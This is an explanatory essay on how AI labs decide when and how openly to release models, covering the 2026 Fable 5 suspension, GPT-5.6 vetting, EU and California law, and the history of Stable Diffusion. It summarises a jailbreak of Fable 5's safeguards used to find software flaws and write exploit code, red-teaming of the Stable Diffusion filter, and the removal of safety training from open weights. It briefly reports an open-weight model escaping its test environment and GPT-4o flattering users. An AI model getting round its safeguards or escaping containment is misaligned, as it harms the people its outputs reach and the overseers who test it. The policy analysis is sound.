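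Judging a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available can understate the danger. Running a large downloaded model takes expensive hardware and some skill, while anyone with a browser can use a hosted one. So a hosted model with weak safeguards can add real risk even when an equally capable model is available for download. Small additions also accumulate. If five labs release similar models in turn, each can truthfully say that its own added little, and no lab is responsible for the total. The company that wants to release the model also chooses the comparison, which outsiders may never see.

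Safety promises seem to have weakened generally. In the summer of 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI and has long argued for drastic action, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so they were not neutral. But they compared published policies, which anyone can check. The four companies have very different owners, so ownership is unlikely to be the main cause.

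### Investors and OpenAI's delayed listing

Investors can also make delay more expensive. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that the company would not list that year and that safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, calls this the first on-the-record confirmation of the delay. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic over safety. His public warning had led to calls for the whole industry to slow down.

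OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 is weak evidence that it gave up money for safety, because the expected date had hardly moved. Stan (2026) notes in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that reports in June had already put the listing in 2027. The reported reason then was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had separately told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Altman may well have been sincere about safety, but OpenAI seems to have had other reasons to wait.

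A stock market listing could make a company more or less cautious. Shareholders who see results every quarter may punish the company for a late product. But they can sue if it hides a serious problem from them, which makes a concealed safety failure more expensive.

In early December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo on preparing to be a public company that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", according to Mint, citing CNBC. OpenAI previously prioritized its number of weekly users, now more than 1.2 billion, most of whom pay nothing. It will now be guided by "time-discounted revenue", which counts a dollar for more the sooner it arrives. By that measure, any delay to a paid product has a cost, even if OpenAI loses no customers.

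OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September, or a little over $4 billion a month. A new model that raised sales by 6% would add about $250 million a month, the same amount that delay cost the large company in the invented example after its rival launched. OpenAI also had reason to hurry because its revenue had stayed roughly flat through November, about 20% below its internal goal, and Anthropic had just completed its own listing.

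Brockman wrote that staff should resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission" and that safety and security should be part of all their work. He did not tell anyone to cut back on testing, and revenue also pays for safety research. Still, he gave staff a numerical target for revenue and only a general principle for safety. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions, but that rule doesn't cover the employees who plan products and launch dates.

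### Proposals for shared limits

Three days before the memo, Brockman and Altman had proposed a way to reduce this pressure. They suggested that leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

In the worked example, if such an agreement made the rival wait too, the large company's cost of delay would fall from $750 million back to $300 million, and more testing would again be worth the money. The start-up would still prefer to release, so the agreement would have to bind it as well.

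Labs would also need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a piece of text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected it to push labs towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it much better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone could then fail to restrict the most worrying abilities.

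Competition law is another obstacle to labs agreeing to slow down, because such an agreement can look a lot like one to restrict supply and keep prices up. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Governments could presumably solve this by granting an explicit exemption.

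The labs have so far agreed to something weaker, a one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The board committee could matter most at Google, where no independent committee is known to oversee the release of Gemini models.

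CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. They now aim to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of December 2026 and to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January 2027. These promises don't limit how capable a model may be or require a company to wait for a rival. Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

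### The suspension of Fable 5

At the start of 2026, the US government had little involvement in release dates. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It gave three agencies 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans.

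Ten days later, on the afternoon of 12 June, the government issued a binding export control directive against two versions of Anthropic's newest model. It barred all foreign nationals from using either, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company had released both versions on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted security partners. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

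The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to research at Amazon. Researchers there had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. So a large technology company with a stake in a lab contributed to the suspension of the lab's flagship product through research, without using any vote or contractual right. It is unclear how the findings reached the government.

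Anthropic made the marginal-risk argument, saying the danger was small because other models could do the same things. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it named the models, so other researchers can check the claim, and the government has published no evidence against it. Based on the public evidence, the suspension probably prevented little harm.

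It did lead Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. One of the four proposed criteria is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what widely available tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. This criterion makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. But if governments used the same scale to decide when to intervene, each capable open-weight release would make similar jailbreaks of hosted models look less serious.

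The order could work so quickly only because Anthropic hosted the model.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was planning its own launch during the suspension. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, at the government's request. It had expected to release the model in stages but not under such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the model was below the company's own Critical level and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks.

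Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. But in a memo reported by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*). OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a full launch but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

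The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). That suggests the review did more than delay the launch, although his remark isn't enough to tell whether the changes made the model safer.

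Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the decision as a green light from the government. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The June order does bar mandatory licensing, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. A company would also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request when a rival had just lost its best product overnight.

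In terms of the worked example, the risk of a sudden suspension by the government is a new reason not to release early. That should make companies more willing to test first, at least for the dangers that officials care about, which in June were mainly cyberattacks.

### A federal framework that few people have read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. It showed the document to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that it was unclear which models it covered.

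The large companies that have seen the secret rule can at least plan around it, but a small developer might not learn that its model is covered until officials contact it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The events of June support that view for Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is much less evidence that the government has put similar pressure on developers of open-weight models.

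Tech Policy Press published an argument that federal review should also cover developers of open-weight models. Most of the worrying incidents so far have involved hosted models, but researchers have reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's system. Review before release arguably matters more for an open-weight model because it is the last chance to keep the model from the public.

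The government may also lack the staff to do this well. The testing centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money and attention.

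### European and Californian law

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 treat hosted and open-weight developers differently. The EU law's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. SB 53, which covers only the models trained with the most computing power, took effect in January 2026.

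The EU exempts some open-weight developers from preparing the technical documents normally required for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use under a free and open-source licence. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't count. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

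The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not people can download it.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

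| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, below systemic risk | Technical documents, copyright policy, training-data summary | Copyright policy and training-data summary, if the licence qualifies |
| EU, systemic risk | Also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The same |
| California, large developer | Published safety framework, report on each new frontier model, incident reports | The same |

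The revenue test in the Californian law includes a developer's affiliates. A small lab that a technology giant controls would therefore count as large, while an independent lab of the same size might not.

SB 53 also treats marginal risk more strictly than the companies do. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form outside AI models. A developer can't use that exception merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

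The same duties can be harder for an open-weight developer to meet, because it may never learn what people do with their copies of the model. The EU's rules on reporting incidents are unclear even for hosted models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "serious harm to property" seems to mean physical property, which would leave out many cyberattacks. The European Commission has tried to fix this in guidelines that also cover serious security breaches involving a model.

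California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, far less than a delay that costs $250 million a month. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $400 billion in sales, that could reach $12 billion, more than the large company stood to lose in the invented example. A start-up with few sales would risk €15 million at most.

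More AI rules are coming in the United States. Crowell & Moring reported that California passed laws in the autumn of 2026 on approving AI auditors, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act in October, which would cover risk management and outside evaluation.

SB 53 gives California no power to approve a model before release. The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance either, but it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one that poses a serious risk. Only the developer of a hosted model can fully comply with an order to withdraw it.

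## Stability AI and the image generators of 2022

In the spring and summer of 2022, three developers had programs that could turn a sentence into a convincing picture. Google described Imagen in May (9to5Google, 2022) but let nobody outside the company use it. OpenAI admitted people to DALL-E 2 in stages and restricted what they could make. In August, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download.

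All three programs are diffusion models, which learn from captioned images and make a new picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step until the result fits the user's description. But their developers made very different decisions, as a snapshot from late August 2022 shows.

| | Imagen | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Nobody outside Google | Invited users | Anyone with a suitable computer |
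| Realistic pictures of public figures | No public access | Blocked | Allowed |
| Violent pictures | No public access | Blocked | Allowed |
| Sexual pictures | No public access | Blocked | Blocked by default, but users could change this |
| How the developer could stop a user | Not needed | Close the account | Only by closing an account on the hosted version |

### Why Google withheld Imagen

Google Research's web page for its image generator Imagen let visitors combine words from a short menu, such as "a raccoon riding a bike", and see a matching picture, but they could not type their own descriptions. Google explained on the page that people might misuse an unrestricted release and that the training data was also a problem. It had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, which was known to contain pornography, racist slurs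 and harmful stereotypes.

In its own small tests, Google found that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. It also drew people less well than other things. Google said it would look for a way to let outsiders examine such models without giving everyone unrestricted access.

Google's human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's, but the company still held the model back. Safety may not have been its only motive. Parmy Olson, in a Bloomberg column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2022), thought large technology companies kept such models to themselves as much to protect their intellectual property as to protect the public. Google also had little to lose by waiting, because nobody was yet using an image generator in place of a Google product. It began offering Imagen to cloud customers in 2023.

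### Staged access to DALL-E 2

OpenAI widened access to DALL-E over about six months. It started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May 2022 it began adding up to 1,000 people a week, and in July it started inviting a million more from its waiting list. By the time OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, DALL-E had more than 1.5 million active users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

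OpenAI barred DALL·E users from making violent, sexual or political images, and it rejected attempts to depict celebrities and politicians (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Michigan Public (2022) reported that the ban on political content extended to pictures of ballot boxes and protests. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for misuse.

OpenAI expanded access slowly so that it could learn from real users before admitting more. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users made over 3 million images in the first weeks, and that OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that people downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations. These results were encouraging,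 but OpenAI had chosen these users partly because it trusted them, and it could count only the violations that its systems flagged.

OpenAI had also removed violent and sexual images from the training data, using a filter so strict that it discarded about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. It reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filter also reduced how often the word "woman" appeared in captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man", perhaps because the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often. An earlier model trained on filtered data drew almost only men when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI corrected most of the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

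OpenAI loosened its rules on 19 or 20 September to let DALL-E users upload and edit pictures of real people's faces (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022)), crediting better systems for detecting misuse. Competition from Stable Diffusion probably also influenced the timing, though better detection may be the full explanation. Stable Diffusion had been free to download, with no such limit, for four weeks, and OpenAI opened DALL-E to everyone later that month.

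### Why Stability AI published the weights

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI, told Olson that he worried more about people lacking access to AI than about the harm his software might do. He did not want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" to control such models. He argued that fake images were going to spread anyway and that people would learn to stop trusting pictures. He expected 99% of users to have good intentions.

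Stability AI's business plan was to give the model away and charge for special access and hosting. DreamStudio, its hosted version, had 1.5 million users by October 2022. If Mostaque's guess was right, about 15,000 of them had bad intentions. Stability AI could close those users' accounts, but it could do nothing about bad actors who had downloaded the model, which had been downloaded more than 200,000 times by then.

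Mostaque argued that fake images were coming anyway, a version of the marginal-risk argument now in Google's and OpenAI's rules. He was partly right, since other groups were working on similar models and somebody would probably have published a good one within a year or two. But in August 2022 the best alternatives were private or heavily restricted, so Stable Diffusion let ordinary people do much more than they could before. Olson used it to make pictures of Boris Johnson dancing and Tom Cruise walking through the ruins of Ukraine. Most looked fake, but she thought some would fool people.

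Stability AI tried a staged release. On 10 August it announced access for researchers, and just over 1,000 of them got the code, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The public release followed 12 days later. Before then, somebody leaked the model and users of the forum 4chan began making nude images with it, ActuIA reported. A careless tester of a hosted model can leak a few pictures or a password, but a single tester of an open-weight model can end the trial for everyone by leaking the model itself.

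Mostaque also told Olson that several thousand developers and supporters had used the chat service Discord to discuss when it would be safe to release the model. This was some consultation, but most of them wanted the model, and there is no sign that they could have stopped the release.

### The filter and the licence

Stable Diffusion came with two guardrails, both described in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. One was a safety classifier, a separate program that checked each finished picture. The other was a licence that restricted how people could use the model.

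Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the filter compared each picture with 17 sexual concepts and blacked it out if it was too close to any of them. The filter therefore ignored violence and gore. It was stricter when a picture seemed to show a child, but still checked only for sexual content. It also mistakenly blocked 8 out of 15 attempts at an innocent picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, while the same request for Joe Biden went through every time. The developers had added the filter only three days before the public release, which left little time to find such problems.

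Stability AI said the filter would remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user", and that users could readily adjust it. Such a filter helps users avoid nudity they didn't ask for, but it doesn't stop someone who wants those pictures. With a downloaded copy, the filter runs on the user's own computer, and the model works just as well without it.

The licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, allowed commercial use but prohibited uses such as exploiting children, breaking the law, and spreading false information to harm others. It did not ban pornography as such. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* explains that anyone who altered the model and passed it on had to keep the same restrictions. A reputable company has good reason to comply, because it can be identified and its customers might ask about its licences. But when someone working at home breaks the terms, the developer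 will rarely find out or know whom to sue.

It is also doubtful that Stability AI could have sued over the first versions, because the licence named the copyright owners as two researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, "and contributors". The criminal law still applied to everyone, but the police have the same trouble finding out what happens on a private computer.

### Who built it and who published it

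The original design of Stable Diffusion came from academics, though people often call Stability AI the model's maker. Rombach and others in CompVis, a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, developed it with Esser, who worked at Runway, an AI video tools company. Stability AI supplied the computing power to train a much stronger version, took part in discussions about development, and publicised the launch.

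Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for using its pictures. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide who had released the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Getty pointed to emails in which Mostaque called the model "our cutting edge open image model". The judge found that CompVis had published the weights on its own pages and that Stability AI had only linked to them. Stability AI therefore had no direct liability for those downloads, although it was responsible for offering the model through DreamStudio.

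The ruling does not settle who was morally responsible, and there would have been no model to publish without Stability AI's money. It also leaves part of the legal question open, because Getty had expressly dropped any argument that Stability AI and CompVis were jointly liable.

The partners also gave the public different messages. CompVis described the weights as "research artifacts" and recommended against using them in products without further safeguards, while Mostaque hoped that billions of people would use them. Two weeks before the release, Apolinário Passos warned in a group chat that someone might make "horrible things" with the unfiltered model and blame Stable Diffusion. Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosted the files, suggested giving the research model and the filtered service different names, but they kept the same name.

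In October 2022 the partners disagreed over releasing version 1.5. Daniel Jeffries, then Stability AI's chief information officer, said the company was taking longer over releases because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal uses. Runway published the version anyway. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, citing a leak of its intellectual property, according to Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles*. Runway replied in a public thread, *Legal issue(s)*, that there had been no breach, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI dropped the request.

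If Jeffries's account is right, Stability AI, despite its reputation for carelessness, wanted to delay the release for safety reasons but couldn't, because a partner had the same weights and the right to publish them. Nobody at OpenAI or Google could have released DALL-E 2 or Imagen this way without breaking their employer's rules. In a shared open project, any partner can release the model, so a delay requires all of them to agree.

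### From version 2.0 to version 3.5

| Version | Date | Who published the weights | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | August 2022 | CompVis | First public versions |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway | More training |
| 2.0 | November 2022 | Stability AI | New model, with sexual images filtered out of the training data |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | Stability AI | Looser data filter |
| XL | 2023 | Stability AI | Larger and better pictures |
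| 1.6 | November 2023 | Nobody | Available only as a hosted model |
| 3 Medium | June 2024 | Stability AI | New design and a more restrictive licence |
| 3.5 | October 2024 | Stability AI | Better quality, with a looser licence |

For version 2.0, Stability AI trained a new model from scratch after using an automatic detector to remove sexual images from the data. Mostaque told users on Discord, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW means "not safe for work"). A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual images can combine the two, and nobody can stop people from using it that way once they have the weights. Stability AI therefore had to remove one or the other, and a general image generator that can't draw children would be of little use.

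Removing NSFW images from the training data was a much better guardrail than the filter on version 1, because it changed the model itself. OpenAI had done the same with DALL-E 2 before letting anybody use it. Many users were furious. Some accused Stability AI of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Mostaque tried to calm users by saying that people could train the missing material back in, which is also the main weakness of the method.

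Users also found it harder to get pictures of celebrities or imitate living artists such as Greg Rutkowski, who had complained about being copied. Mostaque said this was a side effect of switching to a different program for interpreting descriptions. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

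Within weeks, Stability AI partly backed down and loosened the filter. The detector scores each image for how likely it is to be unsafe. Version 2.0 learned only from images scoring below 10%, a limit that had removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI raised the limit to 98% for the last part of version 2.1's training. It had a fair technical reason, since the strict filter made the model worse at drawing people. But it also had a problem that OpenAI did not have with DALL-E 2, because users who disliked the new version could keep using the old one, and a great many stayed with 1.5.

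Stability AI's later releases were more restricted in some ways, and the company disclosed less about them. The High Court noted that the documents published with the XL models no longer explained how Stability AI had filtered the training data. The company never published the weights of version 1.6.

Version 3 Medium caused another protest in June 2024. Its licence was free only for non-commercial use, and small businesses had to pay $20 a month and accept a limit on how many pictures they made. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned it because the terms were unclear. Users also posted pictures it had made of badly deformed people, especially ones lying on grass. Many blamed the removal of nudity from the training data. This is plausible, since artists learn anatomy from nudes, but nobody outside the company could test it properly. In July, Stability AI made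 the model free for anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue. When it released version 3.5 in October, the company admitted that version 3 Medium had not met its standards.

### What the open release made possible

Publishing Stable Diffusion quickly brought real benefits. Within about a week, the programmer Simon Willison was describing tools that turned a rough sketch into a finished picture with the same composition, something he had never managed with DALL-E. Other people had already built a free interface for running the model at home. A letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, joked that the release had done more for "open AI" than the company OpenAI had.

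Stability AI told OpenUK, a British group that promotes open technology, that developers had downloaded its models more than 100 million times. Download counts exaggerate the number of people using the models, because one developer's software may download the same file repeatedly. Still, artists and small companies got a powerful tool for free and could use it without sending their work to anyone else's server.

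In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), prepared for a congressional hearing, Stability AI wrote that open models let developers build new applications freely. Ben Brooks, its head of public policy, told US senators later that year that the company's language models would help with everything from tutoring to drug discovery. Those models never became nearly as popular as its image generator.

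The benefit of openness most relevant to safety is that outsiders could inspect the model. Rando and colleagues could work out exactly what the filter blocked because its code was public. They pointed out that OpenAI had released no comparable details about DALL-E 2's filter. DALL-E 2 may have had hidden faults like the one about Trump and the swimming pool. Researchers also found the most serious problem with Stable Diffusion because they could check its training data.

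### Child abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German nonprofit, built the dataset with computing help from Stability AI. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material.

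Viewing such images is illegal, so Thiel searched for them indirectly. He selected links that LAION's detector had scored as very likely to be unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces each image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. He then looked for other entries that closely resembled the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked results so that the researchers didn't have to.

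Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working by 2023 and the fingerprint databases contain only images already identified.

Stability AI replied that the report covered all of LAION-5B, while the company had used a filtered subset and later trained its models further to reduce any remaining bad behaviour. The first point is partly fair, since an image linked in the full collection may not have been in the subset used for training. But according to the version 1 documentation, the training data contained adult material, and the documentation doesn't mention a filter for it like the one used for version 2.0.

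It is harder to say how much these images contributed to abuse. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but acknowledged that a model can combine children and sexual content without having seen the two together. Mostaque changed version 2.0 for this reason. Removing a few thousand links is necessary for the victims' sake, but it would not have made version 1 safe.

LAION withdrew the collection, then published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 suspect links removed. Thiel had also recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after releasing it, but other people had already uploaded copies.

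People have misused the model. *Stable Diffusion*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, cites a June 2023 BBC investigation that found people were using Stable Diffusion to make lifelike abuse images and selling them online. Stability AI told the BBC that it prohibited such uses and supported the police in pursuing those responsible.

That autumn, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, studied a single dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then generate images offline without being detected. In 2025, it counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 in 2024.

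These figures cover all AI tools, so they can't show how much of the harm came from Stable Diffusion, and by 2025 many other open-weight models were available. Hosted models can cause similar harm if their owners allow it. Around the start of 2026, xAI's hosted chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children, for users of the social network X. After the outcry, xAI could at least restrict the feature, which nobody can do for version 1.5. I think this is the strongest evidence in this case against publishing weights without cleaning the training data first.

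### Stability AI today

Publishing the model made Stability AI famous but not profitable. The company was spending about $8 million a month while earning less than $5 million a quarter, according to *Stability’s Open-Source Trap* in the newsletter rokosbas. Mostaque resigned in March 2024. That June, investors including the venture capital firms Greycroft and Coatue and Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, rescued the company with a reported $80 million. Parker became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who used to run the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive.

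The film director James Cameron joined Stability AI's board in September 2024, and the advertising group WPP invested in March 2025. In late 2025 the company announced partnerships with the games publisher Electronic Arts and with Universal Music and Warner Music. None of these companies is known to control Stability AI, but they have brands and copyrights to protect and are unlikely to want a supplier known for fake nudes. Customers like these may have made Stability AI more careful, much as a large corporate owner is supposed to.

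Stability AI's present commitments are fairly ordinary for the industry. It publishes an annual transparency report, uses the IWF's list of fingerprints to block known abuse images, and works with the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. In 2024 it signed child-safety principles drawn up by the charities Thorn and All Tech Is Human, as did Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It screens requests and pictures on its hosted service and is adding labels there that identify pictures as AI-made. In mid-2025 it tightened its acceptable use policy to ban sexually explicit content, including content made with downloaded models.

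"Fewer restrictions" described Stability AI well in August 2022. The company's hosted service now has most of the same kinds of guardrails as its larger rivals' services, so the phrase no longer fits it. For the downloadable models, the phrase is still about half right. The newer ones have cleaner training data and stricter terms than version 1, but people who run them at home still avoid the filters and account checks, and can train the missing material back in. It is easier to use a copy of version 1.5, which the company's later changes haven't affected.

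## Which guardrails still work when a model's weights are public

Once people have their own copies of a model's weights, most of the guardrails used by labs that host their models stop working or become optional. Stability AI had this problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and any developer that publishes weights faces it too. Filtering the training data lasts best because it limits what the model learns.

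### What happens to each guardrail after a download

Filters on requests and outputs become optional, as they were with Stable Diffusion. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and a company building a customer chatbot may welcome them, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave them off.

Users can avoid account checks and monitoring by running a public model themselves, but this is harder when the model is too big to run at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 through a company's servers. That company could check its customers but may choose not to, and a well-funded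 attacker can rent the chips and run the model itself.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety training is part of the weights, but a user with modest skill and money can undo it. The paper adds that people have already altered thousands of text models to disable their safeguards.

Licences are as hard to enforce for language models as they were for Stable Diffusion. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, cites the alleged use of Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. The analyst firm RedMonk points out, in an article summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, that lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, developers may find any licence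 harder to enforce.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, so pre-deployment evaluation has to catch any serious problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

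Deleting a dangerous model from a site such as Hugging Face will deter many casual users, even when copies survive elsewhere, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Filtering the training data

Mostaque told users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that they could train the filtered material back in. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard this is with a language model. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted a model that knew little about biological threats but was otherwise normal.

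An AI model first drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on risky areas of biology. A simple program then searched the training data and flagged documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In the full version of the method, a small AI classifier checks the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

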